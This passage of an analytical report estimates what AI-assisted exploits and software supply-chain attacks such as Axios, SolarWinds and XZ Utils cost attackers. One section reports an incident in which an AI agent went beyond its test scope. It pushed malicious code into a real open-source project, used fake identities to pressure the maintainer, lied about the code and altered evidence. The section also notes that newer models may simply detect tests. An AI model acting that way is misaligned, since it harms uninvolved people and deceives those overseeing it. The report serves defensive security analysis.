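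Pesoli and colleagues warn that in replays of this kind, a person who knows the flaw, or just the right part of the program, has already done much of the search and can unknowingly build a process that suits that type of flaw. They prefer to measure how long a system takes, on a given budget, to reach its first useful finding without help. Benchmarks also start partway through the job. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of what AI agents spend on looking for flaws, uses the *CyberGym* test, which is based on real open-source programs. In the study's version, the agent receives the program, the exact point at which to feed it data and some guidance on the format, and it succeeds if it causes the right kind of crash. The measured cost therefore excludes choosing where to attack, building the test equipment and everything after the crash.

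The age of a flaw is also a poor guide to cost, because an old flaw was not necessarily hard to find. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old, and Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that gave a remote attacker complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward, and the protections that would normally have blocked an exploit did not apply. It may have survived because few people looked there. Pesoli and colleagues add that someone may already have known about an unpatched flaw, since governments and private exploit developers have been searching the same programs for decades and don't publish what they find.

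### What AI-written exploits have cost

The Firefox test in which Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits cost about $4,000, or roughly $2,000 per exploit. Both exploits were crude and worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox and some other protections. Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them. Anthropic concluded at the time that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

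That ratio changed with Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 181 of 250 trials on the same test (72.4%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The success rate has a large effect on cost. If 250 trials cost $4,000, each success costs $2,000 with two successes and about $22 with 181. The $22 figure is only an illustration, because the true cost depends on Mythos Preview's price and how long it worked. As before, each trial started from a known crash, with the sandbox removed.

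Others have published the cost of exploits for different targets. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, targeted a small JavaScript interpreter, the kind of program that runs the code in web pages. Mohan Pedhapati, chief technical officer of the security company Hacktron, has targeted Chrome twice. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* covers his first attempt, and his own *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes the second, made three months later.

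| Target | Model | Reported cost | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter | GPT-5.2 | About $150 for four parallel runs | At least ten times less complex than a browser's interpreter | Heelan |
| Linux kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | Under $1,000 and half a day | Known flaw; needs an account on the machine and an unusual setting | Carlini and colleagues |
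| Linux kernel, using other flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | Under $2,000 and less than a day | Same limits | Help Net Security |
| Chrome code inside the Discord app | Claude Opus | $2,283 plus about 20 hours of expert help | Code nine major versions out of date | Security Affairs |
| Recent version of Chrome | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | $1,597 and three days | Flaws that Chrome's developers had already fixed | Pedhapati |

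The two Chrome projects suggest that the need for expert labour is falling faster than the computing bill. Security Affairs puts the full cost of the first at about $6,283, counting Pedhapati's 20 hours at about $200 an hour. The second needed only limited guidance from him. The tasks differed, so the fall from $6,283 to $1,597 isn't a clean measure of progress, but it is consistent with the Firefox test results.

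Even the $1,597 covers only the run that worked. Pedhapati also tried two other models, Grok 4.5 and a smaller version of GPT-5.6, on the same task and stopped both when they made no progress. Together they had processed about 890 million tokens, the units companies use to bill for a model's input and output, compared with 2.1 billion for the successful run. Heelan was more careful. His successful run cost about $50, but he gave $150 as the more accurate figure because he had been running four agents at once.

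Larger tests suggest that these were not lucky cases. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench, which has 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, which in a browser is like taking over one tab. On ExploitGym, which has 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software, it wrote working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, though with some protections switched off. For one Chrome flaw, Mythos Preview also made an exploit that almost never failed, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Reliability is one reason professional exploits have been expensive, so progress there matters as much as the number of successes.

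All these tests use known flaws, so they are a poor measure of what a zero-day costs but a much better one of what an n-day costs. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw that some users haven't patched starts with the published fix, as Pedhapati's model did. At a few thousand dollars, a browser exploit of that kind is within the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2, the individual professional hacker, provided the hacker can get a capable model to do the work.

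The lowest figures are for a different kind of exploit. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of $0.084 in model fees per package that its system exploited. Such an exploit confirms that someone could misuse a particular piece of code in a small package, but an attacker would still have to find a service that uses the package and exposes that code to strangers.

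Adding the $20,000 OpenBSD search to the $2,000 Chrome exploit doesn't give the cost of a zero-day exploit, because the search wasn't reported to have found a flaw that gives control of a machine, and the Chrome run began with flaws that other people had found. Carlini and colleagues came closer to a complete zero-day exploit when they worked with Mythos Preview on a web page that took control of the visitor's operating system, using new flaws to get through each layer of defence. But they gave no cost for that work, which included human help, and the result isn't an elite exploit because it works only on people who visit the page.

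Opinions differ on how far AI will lower the cost of exploits. Pedhapati thinks exploit development is largely a solved problem for anyone who can pay for enough computing. Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to divide, with unverified reports becoming cheap while dependable exploit chains stay valuable. Ellis expects experts using AI to keep outperforming AI alone on the hardest targets, and cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which elite human teams built all three winning systems. That contest came before Mythos Preview, which wrote many of its exploits without human help. The evidence now favours Pedhapati's view on known flaws. There is no published figure for how much AI has reduced the cost of a complete, reliable zero-day chain against a phone. Halstead and Righetti's development estimate of $100,000 to $1 million is probably too high for an attacker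 with unrestricted use of a model like Mythos Preview, but any lower figure would be a guess.

### The first AI-developed zero-day in criminal hands

On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit it had seen that criminals had probably developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

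Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. It was highly confident in this inference, but did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

The exploit was far from the kind that brokers pay millions of dollars for. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, so the attackers still needed a valid username and password for each system. Getting these adds a cost that rises with the number of victims. The flaw was also a logic error, an unsafe exception that the developer had written into the login check. Older automated tools tend to miss such errors, but language models are good at spotting them because they can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended.

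SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* argues that the model did well at discovery but the operation failed to turn the discovery into a weapon, and cites the explanations left in the code as evidence. These comments are weak evidence, since they don't stop a program from working, but the implementation errors support the same conclusion. Nobody has published what the exploit cost. Because established groups were behind it, the case also doesn't show that a lone beginner could have done the same.

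Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. APT45 was building a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage by hand. It could accept a high failure rate because each attempt cost little.

### Upkeep and the risk of exposure

An attacker who wants to keep using an exploit has to check it after every update and keep it working, since any update may move something the exploit relies on or add a new defence. Ellis, drawing on talks by the veteran exploit developer Mark Dowd, argues that this upkeep is the cost outsiders most often forget. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of work a month, at which rate upkeep would match the purchase price in just under three years. For the best-defended targets, Ellis says, upkeep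 exceeds the cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. That is a practitioner's judgement unsupported by published accounts, though the broker's payments to Williams for support show that buyers do pay for this work.

The cost per year also depends on how long the flaw stays secret. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days, which Ellis cites, found a typical life of about 6.9 years and a 5.7% chance each year that somebody else would discover the same flaw. At that rate, the chance of a rival discovery within 6.9 years is about one in three. Before upkeep, a $1 million exploit costs about $145,000 a year if it lasts 6.9 years and the equivalent of $2 million a year if it lasts six months. Ellis thinks the RAND figures almost certainly overstate how long a flaw would last in 2026. The AI searches described above are a good reason to agree, because defenders who can search the same code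 for a few thousand dollars are more likely to find the flaw an attacker is hiding.

Using an exploit also shortens its life, because each attack gives the victim a chance to notice the attack, capture the exploit and report the flaw. If an exploit costs $2 million to replace and each use has a 5% chance of exposing it, the expected loss is $100,000 per use, even if the attacker already owns the exploit and pays nothing else. A careful attacker would then save it for targets worth more than $100,000, and use stolen passwords or an n-day against the rest. The replacement cost doesn't include other harm to the attacker from exposure, which can reveal who they are and help defenders recognise their other tools.

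Some attackers lose less than others when an exploit is exposed, because it remains useful to them as an n-day. Ellis reports that in China an elite team may use an exploit first and then pass it to less skilled teams, often after someone has detected it. In 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server before Microsoft knew about them, and others joined in on a large scale within a day of the patch.

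AI could reduce the cost of exposure further. If the attacker in the example could replace the exploit for $20,000 instead of $2 million, the same 5% risk of exposure would cost $1,000 per use. Attackers could then justify using zero-days against many more targets, including organisations that have so far not been valuable enough to risk one on.

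## Estimating what a supply-chain compromise costs

Nobody publishes prices for supply-chain attacks the way brokers do for iPhone exploits, so an analyst has to estimate the cost from the work involved. Outsiders usually see that work only after the attack has ended. The estimates are rough, but good enough to show that the three forms of attack differ greatly in cost.

### The parts of an estimate

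Most of the cost is staff time. People have to research a target, win access to it, write the malicious code and make use of whatever it brings in. Some attackers buy access instead of winning it. Attackers may also have to wait, and they can fail in two ways: the target may turn them away, or someone may discover the malicious code before it has done anything useful. Those two chances of failure belong in the cost of a success:

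*cost per success = preparation ÷ (chance of access × chance of lasting long enough) + release ÷ chance of lasting long enough*

Preparation costs are everything the attacker spends before being able to publish a malicious version, and release costs are everything spent after that. An attacker who never gets in loses the preparation costs but spends nothing on release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that approaching a maintainer costs $10,000 and one approach in five works. Each release then costs another $5,000, and half of all releases last long enough to be useful. On average, ten approaches lead to two releases and one success, at a total cost of $110,000. Someone who saw only the successful attack would count one approach and one release, and estimate its cost at $15,000.

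In this example, a successful approach costs an average of $50,000, so stolen credentials for the same package would be worth buying at any lower price. A maintainer's publishing rights have no reliable public price. A group that already has the credentials from an earlier theft pays almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets are in circulation, which suggests that some groups already have credentials they can use.

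The cost of waiting is harder to estimate. Waiting adds little to the wage bill if the staff do other work in the meantime, but it delays the reward and gives the target time to change.

The low estimates below assume a wage of $25 an hour, and the high ones assume $100. At 2,000 hours a year, $100 an hour comes to $200,000 a year. RAND's OC3 level implies the same wage if its $1 million budget pays ten professionals for six months. The lower wage allows for countries where skilled labour is cheap. Staff numbers and hours are also assumptions, except where a named person or organisation supplied them.

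### Account takeover: Axios

The attackers deceived the Axios maintainer for two weeks with a scheme designed for him personally, according to the account Solar Designer passed on. They copied a real company's branding and its founder's likeness, and invited him to a Slack workspace with fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers. Then they held a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting he installed the malware, thinking it was a missing part of the meeting software. The maintainer called the operation extremely well coordinated.

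The attackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and the second at around 01:00, when outsiders first noticed the compromise. Users reported it on the project's public page, and the attackers deleted the reports using the account they had taken over. At 01:38 another Axios contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm directly. The registry removed both versions at 03:15. The first version had been available for two hours and 54 minutes, including more than two hours after the first detection. Deleting the reports took the attackers almost no effort and may have gained them some of that time.

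Nobody has published a total for the damage. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 computers contacted the attackers' systems, counting only those the firm could observe. Trend Micro saw activity consistent with the attack in government, finance, healthcare and several other sectors. The best-known victim was OpenAI, where a malicious version of axios ran inside the process that signs its Mac applications, according to Penligent's *Axios Developer Tool Compromise, Why OpenAI Rotated macOS Certificates*. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had stolen its signing certificate or altered its software, but replaced the certificate anyway. These reports show that the code ran where it could have done serious harm, but not how much the attackers took.

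A low estimate of the cost is $6,000, for two people working full time for three weeks (240 hours at $25 an hour). A high estimate is $192,000, for eight people working full time for six weeks (1,920 hours at $100 an hour). Both figures are for one attempt. The number of other maintainers the group approached without success is unknown, and the maintainer noted that the attack followed a pattern documented in similar campaigns against open-source developers. If one approach in ten works, the cost per success could be up to ten times higher, though the increase would probably be smaller because an attacker can reuse a fake company and its fake staff.

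Microsoft (2026), like Larsen and colleagues, attributes the attack to a North Korean group. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026 and corrected in August, links the Axios attack to the earlier compromise of three other npm packages (typo-crypto in March 2025, and debug and chalk that September). AWS has medium confidence in the link, which rests on reused code, similar methods and traces of the attackers' servers. For debug, chalk and Axios, the group deceived a trusted maintainer. According to the security firm Wiz, which AWS cites, the debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Few people downloaded the malicious typo-crypto, and AWS thinks the group was using it to practise.

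If AWS is right, preparation for the Axios attack began a year earlier than the maintainer could have known, and some of the cost of that preparation belongs to the other attacks. We can check the estimate by starting from the group's wages instead. If ten people worked only on these attacks between March 2025 and March 2026, their wages would total $500,000 to $2 million, or about $170,000 to $670,000 for each of three operations (counting debug and chalk as one). This is probably too high, since a state hacking group has other work to do, but it includes the rehearsals, failed approaches and idle weeks that the $6,000 figure omits.

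### Build-system compromise: SolarWinds

The attackers who altered SolarWinds' Orion product needed much longer. According to the timeline that SolarWinds published in January 2021, they were inside its network by September 2019. That autumn they tested whether they could change the product during the build, and the October 2019 release contained their harmless trial modifications. They added the backdoor in February 2020, and customers could download it from late March. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build machines. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, while investigating a breach of its own network. The first malicious update came nearly seven months after the first known access, and the discovery came after 15 months. SolarWinds' chief executive later said that the attackers might have been inside as early as January 2019.

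The usual figure for the staff behind the SolarWinds attack comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told a US Senate committee in February 2021 that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had probably worked on it. This is a weak basis for a cost estimate because Microsoft didn't publish a method that others could check. Microsoft was also one of the victims, and a breach is less embarrassing if the attackers had a large team. The figure may include people who worked on the later break-ins at customers rather than on the compromise of SolarWinds itself. Above all, it leaves out how long each person worked. At $100 an hour, a thousand engineers would cost $4 million if each worked one 40-hour week and $200 million if each worked a year.

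A low estimate might assume that a team of ten worked for the whole 15 months, which is 26,000 hours and $650,000 at the lower wage. A high estimate might assume that Smith's thousand engineers each worked for three months, which is 520,000 hours and $52 million. The high estimate is 80 times the low one, mostly because of the different assumptions about staff. Neither includes the cost of first breaking into SolarWinds, which may have needed a zero-day.

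SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the altered update. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said the attackers went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or around 0.6% of 18,000. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used the update to break into fewer than 100 of its customers.

The attackers were after intelligence, so most of the 18,000 organizations were probably of no interest to them. The update was a fixed cost that opened thousands of networks, but going further into each one took skilled manual work, which added to the cost. Each break-in also put the whole operation at risk. If each had a 1% chance of exposing the backdoor (an invented figure), 100 break-ins would carry a 63% chance of exposure, and several thousand would make it almost certain. The backdoor was eventually exposed by a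 break-in at a company that investigates such intrusions.

### Maintainer infiltration: XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils took longer still, and its early stages are unusually well documented because they happened on a public mailing list. The programmer Russ Cox compiled the record in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless change on 29 October 2021, then sent more. At the time, the project depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin.

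Between April and June 2022 two other people, who seem to have had no other presence online, complained on the list that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of June he described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

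Almost another year passed before the attack. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora included it in their development and test versions. On 28 March the software developer Andres Freund identified the backdoor and alerted Debian privately, and he published a warning the next day. By then the backdoor had been available for 34 days, but it never reached the stable releases that most servers run.

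The attack came close to failing for another reason, which would have wasted more than two years of work. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to a different component, which most of the affected systems relied on to load the XZ code. The people working on that component did not suspect an attack, but Cox thinks their change would have defeated it. The project accepted the change on 5 March, so the attacker was by then racing to get the backdoor into distributions before they adopted the change. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker was already hurrying because they knew about it in advance.

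There is no published estimate of the labour, but one can be made from the dates. The operation lasted 126 weeks, from the first change to the public warning.

The low figure is based on one person spending ten hours a week on the project (1,260 hours), plus 500 hours developing the backdoor and 40 hours running the accounts that put pressure on Collin. The total is 1,800 hours, or $45,000 at $25 an hour. The high figure is based on one person playing Jia Tan full time (5,040 hours), three specialists spending a year on the backdoor (6,000 hours), and someone working half time on supervision and the other identities (2,520 hours). The total is 13,560 hours, or about $1.4 million at $100 an hour. The low figure may be closer for the early period, when Jia Tan sent only an occasional small change, but 500 hours may be too few for the backdoor, which was careful work.

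| Case | First known step to discovery | Low estimate | High estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios (account takeover) | About two weeks | $6,000 | $192,000 | Malicious versions available for under three hours |
| XZ Utils (maintainer infiltration) | 29 months | $45,000 | $1.4 million | Discovered before wide release |
| SolarWinds (build-system compromise) | 15 months | $650,000 | $52 million | About 100 organisations broken into |

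All these figures are for a single attempt. On RAND's scale, the low estimate for Axios is within the $10,000 budget of an individual professional hacker, and the high estimate would require the budget of a well-known criminal group. The estimates for SolarWinds range from a criminal group's budget to one that only a leading state has.

The cost and duration of the XZ Utils attack suggest different attackers. A criminal group could afford most of the estimated cost range, but on RAND's scale such a group has several months for an operation, and only the leading states, at the top level, have years. A patient individual could also have done the work in the evenings, so the duration alone doesn't prove that a state was responsible.

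Had the XZ backdoor reached stable releases, it would probably have given its owner much the same capability as one of Halstead and Righetti's elite exploits. The cost range for XZ Utils, $45,000 to $1.4 million, contains their whole estimate for developing such an exploit, $100,000 to $1 million, so this evidence doesn't show which is cheaper. The two differ more clearly in how long they take and how they can fail. A team that writes an exploit can test it privately until it works, while an infiltrator depends for years on the decisions of people outside the attacker's control.

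### What AI makes cheaper

Deceiving a maintainer takes research, fluent writing and believable identities, and AI can supply all of these. Google had already reported AI-enabled social engineering by the group it blames for the Axios attack, but there is no public proof that the attackers used AI against the Axios maintainer. AWS reports that attackers can now produce thousands of lines of coherent code with convincing documentation, plausible work histories and invented maintainers. Reviewers used to catch many malicious packages by their broken language or obviously copied code, and those signs are disappearing. AWS describes this as a general trend and does not say that the group used AI in the four compromises.

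DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reports that Amazon's count of these attempts to get jobs at the company has roughly doubled in a year, and that applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Applying for a job is different from seeking to become a maintainer, but someone who can deceive a recruiter with an invented career can probably also deceive a volunteer who has less time to check it.

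In the invented example from the start of the section, if AI reduces the cost of an approach from $10,000 to $1,000 and nothing else changes, the cost per success falls from $110,000 to $20,000. Half of that $20,000 is the cost of releases, which cheaper deception does not affect. But if maintainers also become warier, so that only one approach in fifty works instead of one in five, the cost per success returns to $110,000.

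In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) learnt by accident how much of this work an AI agent could do by itself. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models had to break into simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

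In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The project was unrelated to the exercise, but the agent had wrongly concluded that corrupting it would give it access to the simulated network. It researched the maintainers, offered a genuine bug fix along with the malicious code and used a second identity to vouch for the first. When a member of the public said the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the evidence. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

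The attempt failed, so it doesn't establish what a successful attack costs, but it does show that a crude infiltration can take almost no human labour. The people behind Jia Tan pressured Collin for about two months, whereas Mythos 5 found a target, wrote the code, created the supporting identities and argued with its critics in a day and a half, without human help. Later agents in the same exercise found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so part of the preparation for one attempt carried over to the next.

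The institute then tested how common such behaviour was by placing eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and counting how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

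These rates count attempts, since there was no real maintainer to persuade. The runs in which Mythos 5 did not attack are more useful for estimating costs. In those runs, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as trouble opening an email or GitHub account, rather than the harm it would do. A human accomplice could remove such barriers in minutes, so an attacker working with such an agent would probably get further than the agent did alone.

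Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked in the same test, but they also recognised much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at spotting tests. An attacker therefore cannot count on every model to do this work, but these results don't give defenders enough reason to assume that the newer ones will refuse.

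### Waiting and earned trust

AI reduces the labour in an infiltration much more than the time it takes. Collin gave Jia Tan control after months of useful contributions, and no amount of computing would have shortened that period. An attacker can buy an old account or fabricate a history of contributions, but neither creates a working relationship with a particular maintainer who remembers who fixed what. Mythos 5 submitted code without such a relationship, and the project rejected it within days.

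AI could, however, let one operator infiltrate many projects at once. AWS has seen attackers publish useful packages and maintain them for weeks or months before misusing them, and much of that upkeep is routine programming. In the low estimate for XZ Utils, the infiltrator spends ten hours a week on the project. If AI did nine of those hours, one full-time operator could build up trust in 40 projects simultaneously. The operator's wages over 126 weeks would come to between $126,000 and $504,000, or roughly $3,000 to $13,000 per project, excluding the cost of any backdoor. Each infiltration would still take more than two years, which a state agency could accept but a criminal who needs money this year could not.

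Running 40 identities together also creates a risk, because investigators who discover one may be able to find the rest. AWS found the typo-crypto compromise by following a web domain connected with the Axios attackers. Greater variety in AI-written code may make such links harder to find, but the operator would still have to put effort into keeping servers, accounts and working habits separate.

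The other loss that remains is the trust itself. An attacker with thousands of stolen passwords can easily replace one, but Jia Tan's standing took more than two years to earn and disappeared in a day. Whoever was behind the name would have to start again at another project, with maintainers who knew about the attack. An infiltrator therefore has good reason to save an earned position for a target valuable enough to justify losing it, much as the owner of an expensive zero-day does.

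### Where estimates go wrong

All three attacks in the table were detected, and estimates based only on detected attacks can be too high or too low. They leave out successful attacks that went unnoticed. The typo-crypto compromise dates from March 2025, but nobody tied it to the North Korean group until 2026, when investigators were looking into something much larger. Unreported failures are also left out, such as when a maintainer ignored a stranger's message.

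Suppose that attackers try to infiltrate 20 projects at $200,000 each. In 12 cases the maintainer never gives them any control and they leave. Three attacks are publicly discovered, and five succeed without anyone noticing. The public would know of three attempts and no successes, and might conclude that infiltration isn't worth the money. The attackers would know that they had spent $4 million on five successes, or $800,000 each. But the public evidence would look the same if none of the 20 had succeeded. XZ Utils is only one case, so it provides very little evidence about how often infiltrations succeed.

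Another common error is to combine the cost of the cheapest kind of supply-chain attack with the harm done by a much more expensive one. Account takeover is the cheapest kind and, as Valsorda's survey suggests, a frequent one, but its cost of a few thousand dollars doesn't apply to an attack like SolarWinds. On the low estimates in the table, SolarWinds cost more than 100 times as much to carry out as Axios, so combining the Axios cost with the SolarWinds damage would overstate the harm per dollar by the same factor.

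Corrupting trusted software does not normally require Smith's thousand engineers, so leading states are not the only ones who can do it. What may have been a handful of people took control of the Axios package from its maintainer in two weeks. Even that operation was elaborate for an account takeover, since it used a fake company and a video meeting, which an attacker who already has a working password can skip.

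## How often each route is used and how much harm it does

The cost of an attack matters only relative to how often attackers use it and how much harm it does. The available figures are hard to combine because some are counts of breaches, others are counts of flaws or software packages, and very few are amounts of money.

### How breaches begin

Exploited flaws have become the most common way into an organisation's network. They accounted for 31% of breaches according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which draws on cases from police forces, incident-response firms and other contributors. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploits overtook stolen credentials, which accounted for 13%, for the first time in the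 study's 19 years.

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, found much the same in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Exploits accounted for 32% of the 2025 cases in which investigators could tell how the intruder got in. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, accounted for 11%, stolen credentials for 9% and email phishing for 6%.

Neither figure for exploits separates zero-days from n-days, which cost an attacker far less. Attackers have many n-days to choose from. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

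The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers first used them. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a patch existed, and six more did so after the patch came out in April. It was therefore a zero-day for some victims and an n-day for others, and the later groups did not have to find it themselves.

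Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that exploitation now begins an average of seven days before the patch. A few zero-days used for months could produce this average even if attackers began exploiting most flaws after the patch.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that about 29% of the exploited flaws in 2025 data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published. If breaches divided in the same way, roughly 9% would have begun with a zero-day (29% of Verizon's 31%). The true share could be well above or below that, because VulnCheck counts a flaw used against one victim the same as one used against a thousand.

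Supply-chain attacks are harder to find in the breach figures. Verizon reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, but this covers problems with many kinds of outside suppliers. Mandiant attributes 5% of cases to third-party compromise, a category that includes break-ins at online service providers. It appears to put corrupted software under "other", which makes up 13% of cases and also includes password guessing and several other methods. If so, corrupted software began fewer than 13% of the cases, and probably far fewer.

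Counting only the first step of each breach also hides some supply-chain attacks. Many of the malicious packages of 2025 and 2026 stole passwords and access keys. If a thief later uses one of those keys to enter a company's cloud account, the investigator may see only a valid login and record the case as stolen credentials. Passwork, a vendor of password software, notes that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which it was the first step.

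### Exploited flaws and corrupted packages

Google's researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

The number of attacks could be smaller or larger than the 90 flaws counted. Several exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, so one method of breaking into a phone could add three to the total. But attackers can also use a single flaw in a campaign against many companies.

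Google could attribute only some of the zero-days to particular users. For the first time, it attributed more to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools to governments, than to governments' own espionage groups. Chinese espionage groups used at least 10. Criminal groups used nine, up from five in 2024, and two of those led to ransomware. At the prices brokers advertise, zero-days are still mainly for states and their suppliers, but some criminals can afford them or find their own.

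Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. If AWS's attribution is right, a North Korean group took over the debug and chalk packages in September 2025. This looks like a switch from zero-days to supply-chain attacks, but the evidence is thin because different North Korean teams may have been involved and the count excludes undetected zero-days.

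The number of known flaws has grown much faster than the number of zero-days. VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 new flaws for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws, and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

Garrity calculated that percentage by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its exploited list in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in the same six months, which works out to about 35,000. Some of the 495 were published in earlier years, so the percentage is not the share of 2026's new flaws that attackers have used. Only about 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, or roughly 0.6% of the 35,000. More of the new flaws will join the list later, because evidence of exploitation often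 takes months to appear.

The number of exploited flaws can also rise while their share stays the same. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November 2026, VulnCheck would already have added about 1,400 that year, with six weeks left. But in the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws was only 10% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws was 45% higher.

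Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the overall rate. Garrity concludes that AI discovery has had a real but modest effect so far. Researchers had reported these flaws to get them fixed, so they are weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

The informal count mentioned earlier includes four major open-source supply-chain compromises in 2025 and two in the first quarter of 2026. Many more followed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious version of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden, and the version number suggests it was released in April. In May, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. On 19 May, an attack on AntV, which makes charting tools, used one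 maintainer's account to spread malicious code across 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026).

*Miasma supply chain attack* (Snyk, 2026) covers an attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June. The ChainDrop worm followed on 4 August. Later that month, North Korean hackers compromised arrayref, a popular package for the Rust programming language, according to *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026). In October, ChainDrop infected Tensorlake's software development kit, according to *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026).

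These seven incidents differ too much in size to count equally with the earlier ones. The Red Hat packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week, and the AntV packages about 16 million. The incidents are also not independent. The full source code of the Shai-Hulud worm became public on 12 May, according to *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026). Researchers warned almost immediately that this would make such attacks easier for newcomers. Supply-chain attacks became more frequent in 2026 partly because attackers kept reusing the same program.

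### Attacks that nobody counts

The largest gap in the data is states' secret use of zero-days. Every zero-day in Google's count for 2025 has a patch, so the software's maker must have learnt of it. If an intelligence agency is using a flaw that nobody else has noticed, that flaw will be counted in a later year or not at all.

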